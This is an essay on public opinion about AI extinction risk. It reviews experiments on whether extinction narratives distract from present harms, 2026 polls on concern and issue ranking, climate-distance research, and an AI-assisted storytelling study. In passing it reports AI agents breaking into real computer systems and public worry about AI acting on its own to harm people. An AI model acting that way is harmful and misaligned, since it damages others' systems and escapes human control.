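If worry is a finite pool, reading about extinction should make people less concerned about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

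One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. In the first experiment, participants then rated whether AI would cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

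The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale for what AI could cause. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
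| AI could cause them (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likely within ten years (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significant if they happened (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 was still clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold (0.051 against 0.05). It is the one result that favours the critics, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

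Even after reading the alarming headlines, participants also considered extinction and similar catastrophes much less likely than present harms such as biased software and lost jobs. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Scope neglect could explain this, or people may have already scored job losses so high on the ten-point scale that they had little room to rate extinction higher. Either way, the low likelihood ratings suggest that many people neglect extinction because they doubt it will happen. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called extinction from AI "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so a wish to defend the advocates is unlikely to have shaped the findings.

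The experiments are evidence against a finite pool of worry, at least within the subject of AI and after a single reading of five headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislature with limited time must take time from one issue to give it to another. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other social issues, but their article does not report the answers, so we cannot tell from it whether AI draws worry away from climate change, as Agar and Vilaça fear.

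Much of the distraction objection concerns institutions, and experiments on individuals can't settle that part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, makes this point about the Zurich results and lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the open questions. Bareis and colleagues cite California's bill SB 1047 as an example of policy shaped by fear of catastrophe. The bill, which the governor rejected, would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable. Critics said such bills steered American debate away from present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The committee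 added that it could not rule out a catastrophe.

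## Voters who expect extinction but rank AI low

Very few Americans tell pollsters that AI is one of the most important issues in politics, even among those who say that AI will probably end humanity. This suggests that fear of extinction is not crowding out other concerns.

The clearest evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by *The Argument*, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

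### How far the two answers overlap

If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI high, then 2% expect it and rank AI high. So about 7% of the voters who expect extinction (2 out of 27) put AI in their top two. The other 4% of voters who rank AI high are about 5% of the 73% who don't think extinction is likely.

The gap between 7% and 5% may not be real. *The Argument* published whole numbers, so the share of voters who gave both answers could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. That would put the 7% between about 4% and 11%, and the 5% between about 3% and 7%. Only about 60 people in the sample gave both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters would give both by chance, slightly less than the 2% who did.

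Expecting AI to end humanity therefore seems to have little effect on whether a voter ranks AI high. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, so they presumably ranked it there for another reason. That reason may be jobs, since McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report growing worry that AI will take people's jobs.

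The poll's headline, that a quarter of voters "don't care", overstates the result. Voters could choose only two issues, so someone who picked prices and health care may well have ranked AI third.

### One question since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). A year later the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults that used the same words, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Concern about extinction then rose during 2025. It was not simply following worry about work, because YouGov found that fewer people than in March of that year expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

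Concern later rose among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

New evidence about AI can't easily explain this split by itself, because both groups had access to it. The groups may follow different news, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which probably carries more weight with conservatives. On Hanson's account, people's opinions about distant matters serve mainly to make a good impression on others, so those opinions should follow political loyalties. But Americans' opinions about the economy also follow party, and the economy isn't distant to anyone, so the split is weak evidence for Hanson's account.

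### Three polls in September 2026 and what they asked

Three other polls came out in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. In one, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. This partisan gap was smaller than the ideological gap in YouGov's series.

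CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Harm to people is a much less severe outcome than extinction.

The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government, whereas most advocates warn about machines that nobody controls.

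Wording can also lower the figure. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, when the question didn't specify AI. More were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%).

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
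| Anadolu Agency, September 2026 | At least a significant risk that AI could destroy humanity | 37% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Anadolu Agency, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

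Some of the differences are due to timing, since *The Argument* did its polling before most of the summer's news. It also polled registered voters, while the other polls covered all adults. But the wording would produce large differences even if the same people answered every question on the same day. People who call extinction "likely" must think it fairly probable, but they can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" humanity while giving extinction almost no chance, because a threat may come to nothing. Even some of the 17% who told Public First that it was "almost certain" may have meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity.

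A question about concern is also ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. "How concerned are you about the possibility" can mean how worried a person is, given how likely they think the outcome is, or it can mean how bad they think the outcome would be. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance can answer "very concerned" in the second sense, since nearly everybody would find it dreadful.

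Asking for a number avoids this confusion. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how probable it was that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, because many people answered near the bottom of the scale while the rest were spread across it. A sceptic and an advocate could therefore each quote an accurate figure from the same survey to support their view.

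Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Public First that the risk is moderate, and *The Argument* that extinction is not likely. So the public's views are more consistent than the range from 27% to 73% suggests, and a campaign that quotes only the 73% misleads readers about how many people expect a catastrophe.

### AI's rank at the midterms

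AI's ranking also depends on how many issues a pollster lets people choose. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked voters to name in their own words the one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about (*As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center*, 2026). Economic issues accounted for 29% of answers, followed by government ethics, immigration, health care, foreign policy and Trump. Pew listed answers down to 4%, and AI was not among them.

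When *The Argument* asked people to choose two issues, 6% chose AI. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, people could count many issues as among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The summer's events probably also increased AI's share, but the questions were too different to tell by how much. AI was still well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

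In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished the day before the 3 November election, 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living as their top issue, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*). The remaining 13% covers every other answer, so at most 13% chose AI.

Congressional staff expected voters to rank AI low. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staff, 93% thought inflation and the cost of living would be among voters' top three issues, and 6% thought AI or data centres would be. A legislator whose advisers believe this has little electoral reason to spend time on AI, even if many constituents say they are worried when pollsters ask about it.

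### Why so few rank it high

There are two facts to explain. Few voters rank AI high, and those who expect extinction hardly rank it higher than anyone else.

AI's low ranking is the easier fact to explain, because voters had urgent problems in 2026. Fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February, and in the poll that Lange reports, 49% of Americans thought their household finances had got worse since January 2025. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war. Limited to two choices, many voters would have chosen these problems over AI.

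But urgent problems don't explain the second fact. Voters who expect extinction pay the same fuel prices as everybody else, and they have an additional reason to rank AI high. That reason should make them rank it much higher than other voters do, but it doesn't.

Some of these voters may rank AI low because they expect extinction to come late. Jain gives no date for the extinction that voters thought likely, so some may have had the very distant future in mind. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans said that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in three centuries can reasonably vote on more immediate concerns, such as petrol prices.

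Other possible causes of extinction also rank low. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. None of these is on Pew's list of issues voters wanted to hear about, though some who answered "foreign policy" may have meant nuclear war. So the gap between belief and ranking probably has less to do with AI than with how people treat extinction or answer questions about it.

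Many people who call extinction likely may hold that view only weakly. Someone who has never thought about the subject can still pick an answer when an interviewer reads out the options, and that answer would not affect how they rank issues. In Public First's polling, 17% said extinction was "almost certain", nearly three times the share (6%) who had put AI in their top two issues a few months earlier. The samples and dates differ, but it is hard to believe that all of the 17% expect extinction as concretely as they expect everyday events.

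A British survey found a similar pattern. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. When YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from in 2023, 17% chose AI and only 38% chose climate change. The figure for climate change was lower partly because people chose fewer causes when they had a list, yet the figure for AI was still higher.

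Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out because they fear looking silly. If the first is right, many people who tell pollsters they expect extinction seldom think about it at other times, so its low ranking is unsurprising. The second would mean that the science-fiction label discourages people from mentioning a belief they hold. However, a fear of looking silly should matter less in *The Argument*'s poll, where voters could put AI in their top two because of jobs or data centres without seeming to worry about extinction.

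Still, many people seem to have a real but loosely held opinion about whether AI could end humanity, which a new event or a political leader could change. In YouGov's 2023 results, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, so frequent users may worry more readily in general, but the nuclear result suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The steady rise among liberals would also be odd if people were choosing their answers at random.

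Helplessness fits the evidence less well. Individual voters can do almost nothing about either AI or the war with Iran, yet 64% counted the war among their most important issues. Most Americans also don't seem to think that government is powerless. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But people can support a rule without believing that it would work, so voters may still doubt that any law could prevent extinction.

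The explanation closest to far-mode thinking came from Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with the magazine's editor. They argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compared it with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, polls gave little idea of how much the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to raise AI's ranking. The poll gives them some support, because voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. However, voters who have seen AI at work also have more evidence about what it can do, which could explain the result without any change in how abstractly they think.

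Many voters care about data centres, the most visible part of AI. In the poll reported by Lange, 42% of registered voters called limiting their construction very important or the most important issue, slightly more than the 38% who said so about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports. Large majorities of midterm voters opposed building data centres in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, the exit poll published by CBS News (2026) showed that voters who opposed them backed the winner, Sherrod Brown.

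The 42% is not comparable with the 6% in *The Argument*'s poll, because respondents did not have to choose data centres as one of only two issues. Data centres also differ from extinction in ways other than closeness. Nobody doubts that a data centre will exist if the company gets its permit, and residents can ask their county to refuse the permit.

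## Bringing other distant risks close with climate messages and personalised stories

Extinction and a data centre differ in more than how close they feel, so polls can't isolate the effect of closeness. An experiment can change how close a risk feels while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have run many such experiments on climate change, which campaigners have tried for years to make feel less remote.

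### The advice to bring climate change closer to home

The usual advice to climate campaigners was to make the subject local, near-term and personal, for instance by talking about floods in the listener's county this decade instead of a melting ice sheet in 2100. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) set out the reasoning in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*. Nearby effects are easier to picture and matter more to listeners, so hearing about them should make people feel more vulnerable and concerned, and that concern should lead them to act.

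A British survey seemed to support this. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) used interviews that Ipsos MORI conducted with 1,822 people in early 2010. People were more concerned about climate change, and more prepared to use less energy, when they were surer of it and expected it to come soon and to affect their own area and people like them. In the University of Nottingham's announcement of the results, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, Alexa Spence said that climate change is abstract, and that people are more likely to act sustainably "if we make it more real" for them.

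But few of the people in the survey seemed to find climate change remote. About 53% expected it to affect their local area, and 30% did not. 41% said Britain was already feeling the effects, and very few thought the effects would start more than 50 years in the future. The main exception was that 46% thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries, while 36% disagreed.

The link between distance and action is also hard to interpret. Spence and colleagues combined nine answers into one distance score, and four of the nine were about whether climate change is real, caused by humans, exaggerated or disputed among scientists. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax gets a high distance score and sees no reason to save energy, but a message about local floods may not change their mind. The link was also reversed for one answer. Among people whose other answers were alike, those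 who thought climate change would mostly hit developing countries were *more* prepared to use less energy. Some people apparently act out of concern for distant strangers, and Spence and colleagues recommended that campaigners describe distant effects as well as local ones.

The British answers were not unusual. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed the research and concluded from opinion polls that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by. If they are right, distance can't be the main reason people do so little about it. Van Valkengoed also told Grist that the myth that the public finds climate change distant may help explain why people underestimate how much others care about it. Advocates who keep repeating that nobody takes extinction by AI seriously could have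 the same effect.

### Testing the advice

Local and distant messages often differ in more than distance because they describe different disasters, such as a forest fire near home and a rising sea elsewhere. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018), in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, avoided this problem by telling everyone about the same place, the Maldives. In two experiments, American participants did a visual task that made the islands look relatively near or far away. In the second, they also watched and summarised a video about the threat climate change poses to the islands. Participants who had seen the near version judged the Maldives to be closer and described the effects there in more concrete language, a clearer result than Calderon and colleagues later found for distance in space. But they supported climate policies no more than the other participants.

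An American who learns that the Maldives are a little nearer than they thought might reasonably see no reason to change their views on policy. Other researchers therefore used their participants' own surroundings. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, found only four earlier experiments on whether such local messages increase people's motivation to act. In one, people read about climate trends in either their own region or the whole country. In another, Britons saw a flood map of Britain and photographs of flooded British streets, or similar material about continental Europe. A third compared local information, global information and no information. The local version made no difference to support for action in any of these three.

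The fourth study had a more encouraging result but a weaker design. People who saw a poster about a danger to their own area became more engaged with climate change than people who saw no poster, but people who saw a global poster did not. The researchers never compared the local and global posters directly, and some of the local posters described forest fires or beetle infestations while the global one described rising seas.

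Messages about near dates have worked little better than messages about near places. The University of Maine's *MPBN interviews Rickard about climate change communication study* describes an experiment in which about 400 people in New York and Singapore read that the climate in one of the two cities would leave its historical range in 2020, 2047 or 2066. The message had little effect on how risky they thought climate change was or on their support for policy. Political ideology mattered more, especially among American conservatives. Similarly, Chu and Yang's *Taking climate change here and now* (2018) reports an experiment with 1,086 adults in which a nearby and familiar example brought liberals' and conservatives' perceptions of climate change closer together, but support for policy still depended on their values and worldview.

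The largest comparison, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 methods of persuasion, chosen from those experts considered most promising, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant received one of the methods or, as a control, a passage from a novel or similar text. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future, about what the writer was doing to protect the climate, raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points.

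Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task in which they searched pages of numbers for certain combinations. Those who had seen the message that made climate change feel closer completed slightly fewer pages than the control group. This may be because they had already spent longer on the study, since the methods that reduced tree planting also took the most time. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this difference in time, five of the methods increased planting, but the message about closeness did not.

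*Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 studies that only measured distance and 34 that tried to reduce it. In the first group, people who felt farther from climate change did less about it, with a correlation of −0.24. In the second, which had 57,855 participants, the average effect on action was a correlation of 0.03, or about 0.06 SD. The simplest explanation for the gap is that distance doesn't cause most of the inaction. People who care about climate change may come to see it as close, and people who reject the science may both call it distant and do nothing.

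Some messages do better than average. Langlais and colleagues found larger effects when researchers reduced several kinds of distance at once, and estimated that under the best conditions the correlation with people's own intentions could exceed 0.10. In *Climate Change in Your Backyard*, Sparks gave Californians messages that stressed nearness in both time and place, and found an 11% increase in writing to policymakers compared with a placebo group. This exception is important because advocates want the same kind of action from people who worry about AI.

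### Why a closer threat may not lead to action

Brügger and colleagues (2015) offered three explanations for the disappointing results. The first comes from construal-level theory, which predicts that closeness draws attention to practical details and away from values. The practical details of acting on climate change include cold houses and cancelled flights, while the benefits remain diffuse. Someone who cares about nature in general might therefore do less after a local message.

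Brügger, Morton and Dessai tested a version of this idea. They gave 80 British psychology students a text about climate change that referred either to the UK or to the whole world. The students who read about the UK relied more on fear when judging the risk and deciding what to support, while the others relied more on how sceptical they were. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to vary how much fear people felt, but the pattern appeared only for the fear that participants reported, not for the researchers' manipulation. The researchers didn't find the theory's central mechanism either. When the students sorted 30 effects of climate change into groups, much as the students in 2002 had sorted camping gear, those who read the near text did not make significantly more groups than those who read the distant one.

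The second explanation is that not everyone cares about the place where they live. A message about a threatened town will move someone who loves the town, but someone who feels like a citizen of the world may respond more to a message about the planet.

The third is that a threat can become too personal. People who feel endangered and see nothing useful they can do may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or leave it to governments and large companies. This makes them feel better without reducing the danger. Local messages can also backfire. The 2035 Initiative's *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* reports that maps of projected flooding can make residents less concerned, while information about longer commutes makes them more concerned. Both are local, but residents already commute every day.

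Another possible explanation is that the messages never made climate change feel much closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail*, found that felt distance responds inconsistently to attempts to reduce it. A paragraph or a map is a weak tool, and if it hardly changes how close a threat feels, finding no effect on policy support doesn't show that closeness is useless. To test this, researchers need a tool that changes closeness a lot.

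### The As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a website where people write a story, with help from an AI, about how a particular event would affect their own lives.

Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. One AI agent uses the answers to write an opening in which the event reaches the participant. A second agent predicts what would happen to that person, and a third turns the opening and the predictions into a plot. The participant sees only the opening and continues it in the first person. When they pause, a fourth agent with access to the plot suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore by typing on. Early testers disliked suggestions that described their feelings, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed the software to leave thoughts and emotions to the participant. Participants accepted about 17% of the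 suggestions. The AI mostly added details of the setting, such as streets and kitchens, while participants expressed worry in their own words.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two experiments with American adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, with 1,007 people, was about government funding for science. The main group spent about six minutes writing with an AI about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the same software to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. This group was included to test whether writing with an AI has an effect regardless of the subject.

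The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same three groups but was about a cyberattack on satellites. The main group wrote for seven minutes about living through the attack, and the expert-written story came from a NATO workshop.

Afterwards, participants rated psychological closeness, or how connected a risk feels to their own lives. For example, they said how clearly they could imagine the effects on themselves and how relevant the issue felt. They also answered questions about policy. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the main group scored than each of the other groups.

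| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Writing the story made both risks feel much closer, by almost the same amount. Most of the change was among people who would otherwise have felt the issue had very little to do with them. Participants who disliked AI responded about as strongly as those who liked it. Attitudes to satellite security changed a lot, but attitudes to science funding hardly changed.

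The expert-written stories show even more clearly that a story can make a risk feel much more personal without persuading readers that the government should do more about it. Subtracting the table's rows shows that, compared with unrelated writing, the stories raised closeness by about 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites, far more than most climate messages are likely to achieve. Yet they changed policy attitudes by only about −0.06 and 0.13 SD, and both figures could be due to chance.

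### Why attitudes changed on satellites but not on science funding

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that closeness changes people's views most when those views are not yet firm. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Political ideology also explained more of the differences in attitudes to science funding (3.9%, against 0.7% for satellite security), and participants mentioned their existing opinions on it roughly twice as often.

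Familiarity also mattered within the first experiment. Before it began, participants rated their familiarity with science funding from 1 to 7, and 488 chose 1 or 2. In this group, writing raised closeness by 0.55 SD and policy support by 0.32 SD compared with the expert-written story. Among the other 519 participants, closeness rose by only 0.16 SD and attitudes hardly changed. In the satellite experiment, effects were again larger in the less familiar group, but the difference between the groups was statistically clear only in the comparisons with unrelated writing.

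This explanation is plausible, but Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't vary how firm people's opinions were, and the two experiments used different questions. In the first, only two questions measured attitudes. One asked how much participants had personally benefited from American science over the past decade, which a story about an imaginary delay gives them little reason to reconsider. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research. After seeing such small changes, Ashkinaze and colleagues wrote seven new questions for the satellite experiment about the importance of the issue, spending, and what participants would do about cuts. One asked how important satellite security was to participants personally, which is close to asking how relevant it feels. But compared with the expert-written story, writing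 the story also raised support for spending by 0.51 SD and willingness to oppose cuts by 0.41 SD, so this overlap can't account for the whole effect.

### What the mediation analysis can show

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether attitudes changed because the risk felt closer. This kind of analysis estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied how much the treatment changed closeness by how strongly closeness went with policy support among people who had the same treatment. For satellites, this indirect effect was 0.24 SD compared with the expert-written story and 0.54 SD compared with unrelated writing.

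The first number is a causal effect because Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned the writing tasks at random, but the second is only a correlation. Participants weren't randomly assigned to feel close to satellites, and they answered the questions about closeness and policy in the same sitting. Someone who already wanted more spending on satellites might call the issue relevant for that reason. The story might also have taught people something that affected both answers. Many participants said they had discovered how much of their lives depends on satellites, including card and phone payments. They may support protecting satellites because they learned this, not because they feel closer to the issue.

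The science-funding results show how the method can mislead. Compared with unrelated writing, the story had an estimated effect through closeness of 0.33 SD, but its total effect on attitudes was only 0.10 SD. If the 0.33 estimate is right, something else about the story must have reduced support by about 0.23 SD. Some participants said they became absorbed in their own medical problem and lost sight of funding policy, which might have reduced support. But the correlation between closeness and support may instead overstate the effect of closeness.

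Ashkinaze and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the indirect effects. It would have to produce a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 in the first experiment and at least 0.56 in the second. A weak common cause therefore could not explain the effects away, but general interest in an issue could plausibly be strong enough to do so.

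### What carries over to extinction by AI

Neither the climate experiments nor the As-If Machine tested extinction by AI. The finding most likely to apply to it is that making a risk feel close does not reliably increase support for policy, because this held for climate change, science funding and the expert-written story about satellites.

Advocates may find AI easier than climate change in some ways. Many people already thought that climate change was happening around them, so messages had limited room to make it feel closer. Extinction by AI probably leaves more room. Saving energy is also inconvenient, whereas supporting rules for AI companies would not noticeably inconvenience most voters. Many people's opinions about extinction also seem loosely held, as opinions about satellites were, although the growing gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that this may not last.

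Most Americans already support safety rules for AI, so advocates need to raise the issue's salience more than they need to win agreement. The satellite experiment came closest to measuring salience, because participants rated how important the issue was compared with others and said whether they would vote against a candidate who wanted to cut funding. Both measures rose, but participants answered minutes after writing the story, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week, let alone until an election.

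Other features of these methods don't fit extinction at all. A climate campaigner can show people in Miami a flood in Miami, which is a smaller, local instance of the global problem, but extinction has no local instance to show. A speaker can truthfully say that everyone in the listener's town would die too, but that doesn't give the listener anything to go and look at.

The As-If Machine also depends on a participant who lives through the event. The patient waits 14 months, and the shopper finds that the card no longer works. In a story about extinction, the writer and everyone else die. The story could instead cover the weeks before, when the power fails and the shops are empty, but then the writer is imagining a survivable disaster, which might increase support for emergency generators but not for limits on AI. The letter to a child, the best method for raising support for climate policy,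 would be easier to adapt because a parent can write about what they did to keep AI safe, though it still assumes that the child will be alive to read it.

Credibility would also be a greater problem for a story about extinction. The 14-month wait made the danger feel real to some participants, but others didn't believe that detail. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". That story described a temporary loss of satellites, whose role in card payments anyone can look up. An extinction story would need many more steps that readers can't check against their own lives.

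Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that their storytelling method could make an invented risk feel personal as easily as a real one. An advocate who used it to warn about extinction from AI might leave people more worried without giving them any better reason to think that AI will kill them.

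## Talking about job loss and children instead of extinction

Campaigners have no example of AI causing extinction to point to, but AI already does other harm that people can see. A parent can read about a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and an office worker can watch a colleague lose a job to software. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues advise advocates to start with such harms instead of extinction. They argue that politicians will defy the technology industry only on issues that the public ranks high, and that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not raised AI's ranking.

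Trippenbach and colleagues draw part of their evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from almost nothing when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but hardly moved that November, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and react to the news, so a jump in one month is weak evidence of lasting interest.

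### Three proposed causes

Trippenbach and his co-authors think warnings about extinction fail because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the warning that refers to themselves. Construal-level theory proposes a different mechanism, in which distance makes people think abstractly. Saying "you and your children" should help if extinction fails to move people because it feels remote, but it should make matters worse if they are avoiding the thought of dying.

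The idea about death comes from terror management theory, according to which people keep their fear of death in check by believing in something that will outlast them, such as their nation or religion, and hold more strongly to those beliefs when reminded of death. In the standard experiment, American participants write about either their own death or dental pain, spend a few minutes on something else, and then rate an essay that criticises the United States. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the essay more harshly.

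In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported five studies of this kind and failed to reproduce the effect. In the first, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending. They rated the essay no differently from people who had written about dental pain, though with groups this small only a large difference would have shown up. Psychologists in 21 laboratories had earlier repeated a similar 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people and found an effect of 0.07 SD, which could be due to chance.

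The more modest claim that writing about death brings death-related words to mind has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested more than 3,400 people in 11 countries and confirmed it in *Registered Replication Report*. (One task was to complete "coff" followed by two blanks, which can become "coffee" or "coffin".) But people who are thinking about death may still listen to a warning.

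Research suggests that frightening messages often persuade people. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* found that an article meant to frighten readers about existential risk from AI raised their estimate of the risk more than a hopeful or mixed version did. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of a control group, although readers found that article less credible. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, similarly found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

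Some of the examples in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also count against the idea that people avoid thinking about death. A teenager's suicide is a reminder of death, yet people looked for news about it. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion. Trippenbach and his co-authors reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many still remembered the Second World War. This may explain why nuclear war felt real to them, but not why they were willing to think about dying in it.

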